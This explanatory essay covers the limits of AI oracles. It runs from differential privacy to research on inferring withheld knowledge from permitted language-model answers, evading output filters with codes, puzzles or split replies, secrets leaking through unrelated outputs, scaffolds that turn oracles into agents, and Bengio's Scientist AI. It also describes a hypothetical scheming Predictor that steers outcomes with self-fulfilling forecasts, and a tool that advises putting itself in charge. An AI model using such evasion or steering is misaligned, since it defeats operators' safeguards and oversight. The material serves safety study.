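If the operator adds fresh noise each time, though, someone could ask the same question a thousand times and average the replies. Keeping a record and repeating the earlier reply doesn't prevent this, because an inquirer can ask for the same total in different words. Differential privacy deals with the problem through its composition rule. If k answers have privacy losses ε₁ to εₖ, their combined loss is at most

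ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

The losses from separate answers add up because the answers' probabilities multiply. If a record can make each of two answers more likely by a factor of e^0.1, it can make the pair more likely by a factor of e^0.2. Ten such answers have a combined limit of 1, so the inquirer in the earlier example could go from 50% to 73% sure. After fifty answers the limit is 5, and the guarantee no longer rules out 99% certainty.

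The operator therefore has to set a privacy budget, which limits the total privacy loss from all the answers, and stop answering when it runs out. Spreading the budget over more questions makes each answer less accurate. With a total budget of 1 and a hundred counts to release, the average error of each count rises to 100. This hardly matters in a database of a million patients, but it makes the counts useless for a department of 50. There is no formula for the right budget, and Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question.

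The guarantee holds even if the inquirer chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, and no matter what she knows about the other people in the database. Dwork and Roth prove that she can't increase the privacy loss by "sitting in a corner and thinking" about the answers. None of the earlier remedies had this property. The limit on group size, for example, protected the newcomer only until someone thought of a tracker.

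Simple addition also overstates the total privacy loss when there are many answers. Dwork and Roth give a sharper rule, under which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, if the operator accepts a tiny chance that the limit will fail. In their example, a man appears during his life in 10,000 databases whose operators don't coordinate. If each database has a privacy loss of 1/801, simple addition gives a limit of about 12.5, while the sharper rule gives about 1, with a chance of failure of around one in 80 trillion.

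Users can still pool their answers to learn too much if the operator gives each of them a separate budget. For twenty users with a budget of 1 each, the limit on their joint privacy loss is 20, which protects almost nothing. A single budget for the whole database prevents this, but the first users may use it all up.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics, for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues found that it defeated reconstruction attacks and kept the data accurate enough for redrawing voting districts, while each alternative they tested either failed to stop the attacks or made the data too inaccurate. In 2026 the Trump administration banned the bureau from using noise to protect its statistics, as Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. The bureau must still keep individual answers confidential,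 and its officials have conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families, in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), expects that health researchers could lose some of the detailed statistics they depend on.

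### From databases to oracles

The limit on group size has the same weakness as the rule that an oracle may give only direct answers. Both apply to one exchange at a time, but safety depends on the whole set of answers. Resetting an oracle after each answer makes that set harder to check, because the oracle keeps no history to audit and the operator would have to keep one elsewhere.

Oracles and databases also share a difficulty that encryption avoids. A coded message has an intended reader and an eavesdropper, and only the reader has the key. As Dwork and Roth point out, the person who questions a database is both the intended reader and the eavesdropper. The hospital can't give the nurse useful answers about the fire officer while hiding them from someone trying to work out the date of the drill.

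Differential privacy is harder to apply to an oracle. It protects a defined set of records by limiting how much the answers could change if one record were missing. An oracle may answer questions about anything, so its operator has no such set to protect. The date of the drill also isn't anyone's personal record. Like Turing's height, it can be inferred from ordinary facts by someone with the right background knowledge. A differentially private database may reveal such conclusions without violating its guarantee.

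Noise is also less useful for an oracle. A hospital can add noise to a count of 10,000 patients because the count barely depends on any one of them. But the answer to "Will the theatres be empty on Thursday?" depends entirely on one fact, so noise that hid the fact would make the answer unreliable. The operator could borrow a method that social scientists use for embarrassing survey questions. The oracle tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second toss decides between "yes" and "no". Each answer is correct three times out of four and has a privacy loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. That is already more than the whole privacy budget in the earlier examples, and a surgeon can't plan around an answer that is wrong a quarter of the time.

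To set a budget for an oracle, an operator would first have to name the conclusions to withhold, such as the date of the drill, and then estimate how far each answer moves an inquirer towards them. Researchers have begun to make such estimates for language models.

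## How much withheld knowledge can permitted AI answers reveal?

Companies that run language models try to withhold certain kinds of knowledge by training the model to refuse some requests. They often add a filter, a separate program that checks each question and reply. Researchers usually test these defences by counting how often they can get a forbidden reply out of the model. That count would not include the nurse's case, because she worked out the date of the fire drill from replies that were all permitted.

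### Forcing an answer or inferring it

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, describe two kinds of attacker. A security adversary succeeds only if it forces the model to give a reply from a forbidden set. An inferential adversary wants the knowledge and doesn't care which replies it comes from. It can succeed to varying degrees, because permitted replies can slightly or greatly increase its confidence in the conclusion the operator wants to withhold.

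Better training might stop people from tricking the hospital's oracle into printing "The drill is on Thursday", but it wouldn't stop the nurse, because she never had to trick the oracle. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that resistance to trickery gives a "false sense of safety". Such resistance still has some value, because working out a conclusion is harder than being told it. But Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, recovered withheld knowledge from real language models by combining answers that the models did give.

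### Why a filter can't judge every reply by its meaning

A filter can check the form of a reply, for example by looking for words on a list, or it can check the meaning. Most filters for language models check meaning, using a second language model as the judge. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter of this kind can stop every forbidden reply while letting the permitted ones through.

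Part of their case concerns replies that contain computer programs. Suppose the hospital's oracle may write programs that draw up rotas, but not one that would ever put Ben and Carla on duty together. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property of this sort. A filter will therefore be wrong or undecided about some programs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A filter may also still be right about nearly every program that anyone writes. An oracle that replies only with numbers and names avoids the problem.

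Another part of the case, which covers replies of limited length, rests on two assumptions. The first is that the model can rewrite its reply by any reversible rule the user specifies, such as swapping each letter for another. The second is that a forbidden text remains forbidden after rewriting if the reader knows how to reverse the rule, because the reader still gets the content.

Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. A user could let a permitted text stand for a forbidden one. If "ward 7" stands for "Thursday", then the reply "ward 7" reveals that the drill is on Thursday. A filter that checks only the reply can't detect such a code, so any permitted text might stand for a forbidden one, and the filter would have to block every text to be certain of stopping all the forbidden ones.

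The proof assumes that the user knows in advance which texts the filter permits, which is seldom true. It also assumes that the filter can't see the question, where the user would have to specify the rule. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read questions as well as replies, and that they didn't consider filters that examine a model's internal workings.

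Screening the questions doesn't always work either. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful questions from innocent ones. Their proof hides a request inside a puzzle that is quick to set but slow to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and find the request, but a filter that must run much faster than the model does not. The result depends on standard assumptions about cryptography, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but they see little reason to use the untrusted model instead of such a filter.

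The 2023 paper also makes a version of the combination argument: a filter checks the parts of a forbidden text one at a time, while the structure that joins them may exist only in the inquirer's head. No filter can forbid all the parts, because the smallest are letters, which every useful reply needs. But letters alone don't help someone who doesn't know how to order them.

Working systems have had these weaknesses too. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested their earlier filters and found that disguised replies and information split into segments could both get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the replacement, which evaluates each reply in the context of the conversation.

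### Secrets that show in unrelated replies

A filter that checks the meaning of replies can miss a secret that leaks without being stated or implied. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to keep secret, then made ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight models refused to reveal the number when asked directly. But the researchers' software used the unrelated replies to work out every two-digit number held by the two leakiest models, and 82% of the four-digit numbers held by one of them. The software detected no leak from two of the eight models when the numbers had four or more digits.

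A language model calculates the odds of each next word from all the text in front of it, including any secret. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) explains that the secret can therefore shift those odds slightly even when the model is writing about something else. Fairoze and colleagues think much of the leakage comes from avoidance. A model told to protect a number tends to avoid it, and someone who knows the model's usual outputs can notice which number is missing. The models that avoided the number most also leaked most. This way of recovering the secret works only if that person knows how long the secret is and the operator's instructions name the value to protect.

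In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) similarly found that models' stories often revealed a secret word. Their short jokes did not, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the word was.

This favours direct answers, since a bare "42" leaves no room for such traces. An operator can also keep the secret from the oracle. Neither precaution would have stopped the nurse, whose oracle needed to know only about the fire officer and the theatres.

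### Measuring leakage

To compare defences, Glukhov and colleagues needed a number for how much an inquirer has learned. They use

leakage = p(after) · ln[p(after) / p(before)],

where p(before) is the inquirer's confidence in the withheld conclusion before seeing the oracle's answers, and p(after) is the confidence afterwards. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

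Suppose a quizmaster wants to withhold which of Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra is the capital of Australia. A contestant with no idea gives each city a probability of 0.25. After asking an oracle some permitted questions about Australia, she is 90% sure that the capital is Canberra. The leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 nats. If she had become certain, the leakage would have been ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

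The logarithm alone would measure only how many times more confident she has become, so it would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although she still hardly believes the answer in the second case. Multiplying by p(after) gives about 1.98 nats for the first rise and 0.02 for the second. The measure also ignores confidence in conclusions that the operator doesn't mind people reaching. For example, the quizmaster wouldn't object if the oracle's answers convinced the contestant that the capital was Sydney.

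The nurse began with five equally likely days. In the shorter version of her inquiry, each of the four "no" answers ruled out one day, and the single "yes" ruled out none. Her confidence in Thursday rose from 0.2 to 0.25, then to 0.33, 0.5 and finally 1. The total leakage was 0.06 nats after the first "no", 0.17 after the second, 0.46 after the third and 1.61 after the fourth. Most of it came with the last answer, that the fire officer wouldn't be on site on Friday. That answer would have leaked only 0.06 nats if she had heard it first, so an operator can't score an answer without knowing what the inquirer has already heard.

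### Adding up many answers

An operator might still hope to control the total by limiting each answer. Let ε be the most that any single answer may leak, averaged over the replies the oracle might give and counting every conclusion the operator wants to withhold. The composition theorem of Glukhov and colleagues then states that, over k answers,

average total leakage ≤ kε + D,

where D is an extra term for dependence between the answers.

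This example assumes for now that D is zero and sets ε at 0.05 nats. The quizmaster wants to hide which city is right, and full disclosure would leak 1.39 nats. After 27 questions, the theorem limits the average leakage to 1.35 nats, so it still rules out an oracle that always gives the city away. At 28 questions the limit is 1.40 nats, and from then on the operator has no guarantee against full disclosure, although 28 questions may not be enough to cause it.

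Even before that point, the guarantee limits only the average leak. An oracle that leaked a full nat in one reply out of twenty, and nothing in the others, would satisfy a limit of 0.05. The operator also can't set ε from only the replies the oracle actually gave, because ε has to allow for the other replies it could have given. The "no" about Friday leaked little, but a "yes" might have leaked far more.

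The term D matters when answers reveal something only in combination. Suppose the nurse knows the day of the drill and wants to know whether it is in the morning or the afternoon. It will take place during the fire officer's shift. She asks whether the officer and the matron are on the same shift, and learns nothing about the time because she doesn't know which shift the matron is on. She then asks whether the matron works in the morning. That answer alone would also tell her nothing about the drill, but the two together reveal the time, a leak of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Here ε could be zero and the whole leakage would come from D.

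D is zero if the withheld fact alone determines every answer, or if the answers are independent once that fact is fixed. Neither holds for the nurse's questions, because the matron's shift affects both answers. An operator who limits each answer must therefore also estimate D, which requires considering the answers together.

Limiting leakage delays an attacker if the operator can keep the answers from depending much on the withheld knowledge. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a minimum number of questions for learning a hidden property of a language model, and this minimum doubles when the leakage per answer is halved. In its experiments on seven models, attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand questions, which a program could send without much difficulty.

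Making the oracle more accurate can increase the leakage. Liao and colleagues compare a model with an ideal one that has learned perfectly from the same training data. Let R be the probability that the real model's answers to k permitted questions, once someone combines them, yield a forbidden conclusion, and let R* be the same probability for the ideal model. They prove that

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2),

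where Δ measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal ones on average. With eight questions and a Δ of 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.2. If ideal answers would give away the drill nine times in ten, the real ones would do so at least seven times in ten. As the model improves, Δ shrinks and R moves closer to R*. If the ideal answers wouldn't support the forbidden conclusion, though, improving the model brings R down towards zero.

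### Withholding answers at random

An operator can enforce a limit on leakage by leaving some questions unanswered at random. In the randomised-response defence that Glukhov and colleagues describe, the oracle gives its real answer with probability

t = ε / w,

and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. Here w is the average leakage from the most revealing question anyone could ask. If w is 0.5 nats and ε is 0.05, then t is 0.1, so the oracle answers only one query in ten. (If w is no larger than ε, it can answer them all.)

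A blank reveals nothing because its probability doesn't depend on the true answer, whereas the payroll auditor's refusals did depend on it and so revealed salaries. Any answer that isn't blank is also unaltered, unlike the replies of an oracle that tosses a coin and sometimes gives the wrong one.

The defence withholds answers from honest users as often as from anyone else. A manager who asks about Saturday's beds gets a blank nine times out of ten, which reduces the oracle's usefulness to a tenth. The share of blanks also has to rise with the number of questions. To keep the total over a hundred questions to 0.5 nats, even without any dependence, the operator has to set ε at 0.005, and the oracle then answers only one question in a hundred. With two hundred questions, it answers one in two hundred. Either way, the inquirer gets one real answer on average, so the defence works like a quota,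 much as the privacy budget does in differential privacy.

The defence also allows occasional complete failures. If one answer would fully reveal the capital of Australia, w is 1.39 nats. With ε at 0.05, the oracle gives that answer about once in 28 attempts. Someone who asked 28 times, with a new random draw each time, would have a 64% chance of getting it.

The operator also needs to know w, which means finding the worst case among all permitted questions and all the beliefs an inquirer might start with. That may be possible for ten yes-or-no questions about one week in a hospital, but nobody knows how to do it for an oracle that takes any question in ordinary English.

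### When usefulness and safety can coexist

Other defences might cost honest users less than random blanks, but there is a limit to how much less. Glukhov and colleagues prove a general bound on what an honest user can learn, on average, from one answer if the oracle keeps leakage below ε. The most she can learn is the sum of three amounts:

- ε itself
- the uncertainty about her own question that would remain if she already knew the answer to the withheld one
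- whatever the oracle's answer reveals about permitted answers to the withheld question

If the operator has several secrets, the one that gives the smallest sum sets the limit.

The manager's question about Saturday's beds has almost nothing to do with the fire drill, so knowing the drill's date would leave nearly all of her uncertainty in place. The oracle can therefore tell her what she wants to know under the bound. But suppose a surgeon asks which day the theatres will be empty, and they are empty only for the drill. The drill's date would answer his question completely, so the second amount is zero, and he can learn hardly more than ε. A better filter would not help, because the surgeon and the nurse need the same fact.

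The third amount matters when some answers to the withheld question are harmless. The hospital may not mind people knowing that there is no drill this week, so in a week without one the oracle could answer questions about the theatres freely. But the staff would soon notice that it stopped answering them only when a drill was coming.

So an oracle can be both useful and safe when honest questions have little to do with the secrets. The bound is only an upper limit, and a real defence may do much worse. If the operator applies random withholding to every question, the manager loses nine answers in ten, even though hers would have been harmless.

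*SNEAK* (2026) measures a similar trade-off in a game. A language model writes a message that should identify a secret for an ally without letting an opponent guess it. The messages that helped the ally most also tended to help the opponent. Human players helped their allies while revealing much less to their opponents, so the models have room to improve. Such skill would help an oracle's operator less, because the nurse is both ally and opponent.

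### How far to trust the measure

The leakage measure depends on what the inquirer believed beforehand. Suppose three people all end up 90% sure of a conclusion. If they began at 1%, 25% and 80%, the measured leakage is 4.05, 1.15 and 0.11 nats. Glukhov and colleagues could calculate such figures because their inquirer was a language model whose probabilities they could read. An operator with human users has to guess those probabilities. The measure also gives a low score to the person who began at 80%, which is right if the aim is to count what the oracle added. But that last piece of information may be what allows an expert to use everything else they know.

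The tests are also a simplification because Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Specialists hadn't considered the questions explicitly dangerous, and choosing the right option from four is easier than producing it unaided. A high score shows that information got through, but not how much a person could have done with it.

Knowing how to do something is also different from being able to do it. A person could memorise every step of a hip replacement and still be unable to perform one without practice, equipment and colleagues. Liao and colleagues had other language models judge which of two texts would be more useful, but nobody tested whether a reader could act on either. Measured leakage comes close to what the operator cares about when the inquirer only needs to know the secret, such as a date or a diagnosis, but it is much less informative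 about the danger when the secret takes skill to use.

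## Is a system still only answering when software acts on its answers?

In the hospital examples so far, a person has read each answer and decided what to do with it, but software can do both. Programmers use "scaffold" to mean ordinary software that calls an AI model repeatedly and uses its answers.

Suppose 140 patients are waiting for operations and the manager wants fewer than 100. A programmer gives a scaffold access to the booking system, and it works like this:

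1. The scaffold sends the oracle the latest figures and a list of permitted actions, and asks, "Which of these would do most to get the waiting list below 100?"
2. The oracle answers, "Open theatre 3 on Saturday."
3. The scaffold opens theatre 3 in the booking system and fills its slots.
4. On Monday it counts the patients still waiting, finds 128, and adds this result to its notes.
5. It goes back to step 1 with the new figures, and stops once the count is below 100.

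Every answer is direct, unchained and drawn from an approved list, and the oracle never operates the booking system itself. But the hospital's oracle and scaffold together pursue a goal, try another action when one fails, and stop when they have finished, which makes the combined system what Bostrom calls a genie.

The oracle doesn't even have to recommend anything. The scaffold can ask how likely the list is to fall below 100 this month under each action, and then carry out the action with the highest number. If G is the goal and h is everything that has happened so far, it picks the action a that maximises

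P(G | a, h).

Suppose the oracle answers 0.45 for opening the theatre, 0.30 for paying overtime and 0.60 for sending patients to a hospital two hours away. The scaffold sends the patients to that hospital because that option has the highest number. The patients' feelings about the journey affect the choice only if the programmer has included them in G.

### The loop in working systems

Commercial coding agents run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software sends a language model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text it has already sent, and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool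 calls.

Codex sends the whole conversation with each request instead of relying on the server to remember earlier ones. The model starts afresh before every answer, but the work continues because the conversation contains what came before. Resetting an oracle between answers therefore wouldn't stop a loop like this, just as it wouldn't have stopped the manager from building her rota.

Such a loop is easy to write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one in a few lines of pseudocode and compares it to a thermostat. Most of the design work goes into details such as how the program checks that it has reached the goal and when it should stop trying and call a person. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same loop to control robots. It adds moving and grasping to the list of tools, and the model may request only one action at a time because physical actions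 often have unexpected results.

An operator also can't tell from the answers alone whether a system only answers. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses "oracle" for any system that a program can query. An ordinary model and an agentic one both return a response, but the agentic one may have edited files or changed a database before replying. A hospital that buys an answering service needs to know what the service does before it answers, as well as what the hospital's own software does afterwards.

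Testing a system's answers does not replace testing the system together with the software that acts on them. Researchers often assess a model's safety by describing a situation and asking what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes the assumption that these replies predict how the same model behaves inside a scaffold, the software that turns its outputs into actions. The inputs differ, since a questionnaire gives a tidy summary and a real task comes with a mass of detail. The outputs, the interaction with the environment and the model's internal processing may differ too. An oracle might say that nobody should send frail patients on long journeys, and still give a number that leads the scaffold to send them.

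### Karnofsky's case for tools

People argued about the step from advice to action long before these agents existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a group that included Yudkowsky and worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he complained that the group had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent.

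Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings. In his account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then presents the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. He thought that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it has no instruction to bring about a result. He also distinguished tools from the oracles then under discussion, which he saw as agents trapped in a box.

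Karnofsky believed that programmers could almost always separate the calculation from the step that follows it, and so could choose the safer step. The loops in use today suggest he was right about the separation, but it makes choosing the less safe step just as easy. He sketched a tool as a short program whose last line reports the best action. Replacing that line with an instruction to execute the action turns the tool into an agent.

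Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), doubted that even the reporting step was safe. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but nobody could read through the billions of positions it had searched to find it. A very capable tool would have to choose which explanation to show, so its designers would need a way to score explanations. If they scored explanations by how well things turned out, the tool might give a false one that led people to do something useful. If they scored by accuracy, it might favour plans whose predictions came true because people had read them. Google Maps avoids these problems because a driver can take in a whole route at a glance.

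*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, raises the worry that a tool may advise people to put it in charge. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let the AI run things. The hospital's oracle could honestly give this advice.

### Why competition favours agents

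Karnofsky expected some people to object that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would ignore the Singularity Institute's safety research too, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. This is a fair reply to the institute, but in making it he concedes that developers may turn tools into agents.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the competitive argument in detail, partly on grounds of speed. Suppose the oracle takes an hour to choose an action and the manager takes an hour to approve it. However fast the oracle becomes, the two can work at most twice as fast as they do now unless the manager stops approving actions. As the AI improves, the hospital therefore gains more by removing her.

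A person who acts on a system's answers may stop contributing anything of her own. In chess competitions that allowed computer help, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. It can also do anything a tool can, by only answering, so a well-trained agent should never do worse.

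The last step assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also leaves out the harm an agent's actions can do, which was Karnofsky's reason for preferring tools. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting existing text, which requires no actions in the world. The argument about speed seems stronger to me than the one about intelligence, because it holds even if tools and agents are equally intelligent.

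In the forum post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, signed Steve, the writer accepts the competitive argument that people will always have a reason to build something more powerful and less safe, and concludes that society will have to agree on a limit somewhere. A rule that an advanced AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" is at least simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it. A rule about how much freedom an agent may have would be much vaguer. Steve also hopes that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would be harder than removing the restraints from an existing agent.

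It counts against that hope that a loop is easy to write and that a program can read pixels from a screen as well as a person can. One reader also objected that people might remain formally in charge but make little difference. In 2022 Steve added a note saying the post no longer reflected his thinking.

By late 2026 events had mostly gone the way Gwern predicted. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a move from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, explains that companies build agents because their customers want them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report that AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found, confirmed and drafted repairs for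 nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A person reading a model's suggestions and typing them in one at a time could not do this work.

### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for an AI that only answers is the "Scientist AI" from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts, one that forms theories to explain data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. The group wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on building more capable AI safely.

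Bengio and colleagues set out the theory in 2026. It centres on the Predictor, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true if x is. For example, y might be "More than 50 beds will be free on Saturday" and x a description of the state of the hospital today.

By the paper's standard, the right answer is the one Bayes' rule gives. Designers choose a prior, which assigns a probability to every theory before any data come in and favours simple theories. The data then raise the probability of theories that explain them well and lower that of the others. Training pushes the Predictor's answers towards the resulting probabilities, called the posterior. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong, because its data may be poor, but it doesn't adjust its answers to bring about a particular outcome.

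The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has a built-in reset. Along with its estimate, it can list the statements the estimate relied on and give a probability for each. The manager can then check some of the reasoning, which isn't possible with an oracle confined to direct answers.

### "Someone claimed x" and "x"

A language model learns by predicting what people write, and people write to persuade, boast and protect themselves as well as to inform. Bengio and his co-authors worry that a model that imitates this text will also pick up the drives behind it. To prevent this, they propose labeling the data before training.

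Suppose a manufacturer's leaflet says that a new painkiller is safe. The training data include this claim as "The manufacturer's leaflet stated that the painkiller is safe", with its source and date. That sentence is true even if the painkiller is unsafe. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go into the data as plain facts.

The Predictor still has to assess whether the painkiller is safe. When a record reports a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for the record. If the painkiller is safe, that one fact helps explain the leaflet, the trial results and the letters from doctors. If it isn't, the manufacturer's wish to sell it may explain the leaflet better. The manager can then ask two questions, "Is it safe?" and "Would the manufacturer say that it is safe?", and may get very different numbers.

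The method depends on correctly sorting an enormous amount of text. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. They also assume the Predictor will learn what "x" means as a plain fact in subjects where nearly all its data are claims, and they recommend testing this assumption in any system someone builds.

### Training that ignores consequences

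Training must also never reward or penalise the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a requirement called consequence-invariance. The developers fix the data in advance and train the Predictor to match the posterior. They may not adjust it according to whether patients recovered after doctors followed its advice. They also may not train several versions, try them in the hospital and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, since that could select a version that makes its forecasts come true.

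The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If the manager asks what will happen once the hospital publishes a figure, the Predictor treats the publication as an event in the world and predicts what follows. The outcome can later go into the data for a new Predictor, but only as something to explain.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and exchanges only futures that the prior considers equally likely. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

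Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In other words, it can't treat two futures differently just because one of them is the future that someone, or something, would prefer.

The paper illustrates this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If a forecast gives the number a 25% to 75% chance of rising, publishing the forecast makes that the true chance. A scheming Predictor could use this to steer the number to 5, by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. Checking the Predictor's accuracy would not reveal the steering, because every forecast would be correct.

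Symmetry rules this scheme out. Swapping "up" and "down" turns each future into a mirror image that was equally likely beforehand. A Predictor that forecasts a 75% chance of a rise at 2 must forecast a 25% chance of a rise at −2, but the scheme requires 75% at both. The Predictor could still steer towards 0 by forecasting 25% at 2 and 75% at −2, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the situation has.

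A real Predictor will make lopsided errors, so the paper requires only that the training process be symmetric, not that every Predictor it produces be. It acknowledges that testing a system from the outside can hardly establish even that the training process is symmetric.

When several forecasts would each make themselves true, the scaffold in this design chooses between them by rules that people have written, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. As Heitzig observes, the problem of multiple answers then appears in the scaffold instead of the Predictor. This is an improvement because people can audit the scaffold's rules.

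### The guardrail

The scaffold doesn't release the Predictor's answers directly. It first puts them through a guardrail, a check that estimates the harm of releasing an answer and blocks it above a threshold. The designers describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. The Predictor then estimates how likely H is if the scaffold releases the answer, and how likely it is if the scaffold withholds it. The guardrail compares the two on a scale of log-odds:

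excess harm = logit Q(H | released) − logit Q(H | withheld),

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)], and a negative result counts as zero. If the excess harm reaches a threshold α, the inquirer gets no prediction.

Suppose H has a 1% chance of happening if the answer stays secret, and α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance to 1.2% has an excess of 0.18, so the guardrail lets it through. An answer that raises it to 2% has an excess of 0.70, and the guardrail blocks it.

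The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may not hold in a hospital, where a doctor who gets no answer about a drug interaction still has to treat the patient. The guardrail also relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it could let dangerous answers through if the Predictor underestimated the harm of those particular answers.

### What the 2026 theorem bounds

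The theorem in Bengio and colleagues addresses that last danger. Training involves chance, for example in the Predictor's starting values, so the same procedure can produce many different Predictors. The theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering.

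The proof groups Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C × R, so the share across all bands can't be larger. The bound therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either directly.

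The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users who were previously well. Suppose harming each user takes 100 conversational turns that the guardrail wrongly passes as safe. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

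The argument for a small C is that training is consequence-invariant. It never rewards a Predictor for bringing H about, so it does not directly favour Predictors that would. It could favour them only if they happened to share some feature that training favours for another reason.

The example's assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful, because one misconception, such as the belief that slow changes in mood are harmless, could cause all 10,000 at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper counts such a systematic misreading as dangerous. It argues that these misreadings should be rare because they would conflict with much else the Predictor has learned and so increase its loss. This is plausible for subjects with plenty of data, but less so for harms that few people have recorded.

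An appendix gives a geometric reason for expecting a small R. Suppose a Predictor answers a billion questions, of which 10,000 matter for H, and its errors are equally likely to point in any direction. On average, only a hundred-thousandth of its total squared error will fall on those 10,000. A Predictor is dangerous only if that share is far larger, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows. But a neural network's errors don't have to be spread evenly, and according to the appendix, the advantage can disappear if training leaves harmful errors unusually easy to make.

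Researchers could prove the optimistic view wrong by training many Predictors and finding that dangerous ones are common at some level of loss. Finding none would be weaker evidence in its favor, since rare ones are easy to miss.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only harm from hidden goals or coordinated errors in the Predictor. The paper excludes deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If nothing in the data suggests that a new drug damages the liver, a perfectly trained Predictor will rate the drug as safe, and so will the guardrail.

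The theorem also doesn't cover agents that use the Predictor. The waiting-list scaffold needed only three probabilities, which a Predictor can supply. Bengio and colleagues accept that a whole system may be an agent even if its Predictor isn't, and leave the safety of such systems to future work.

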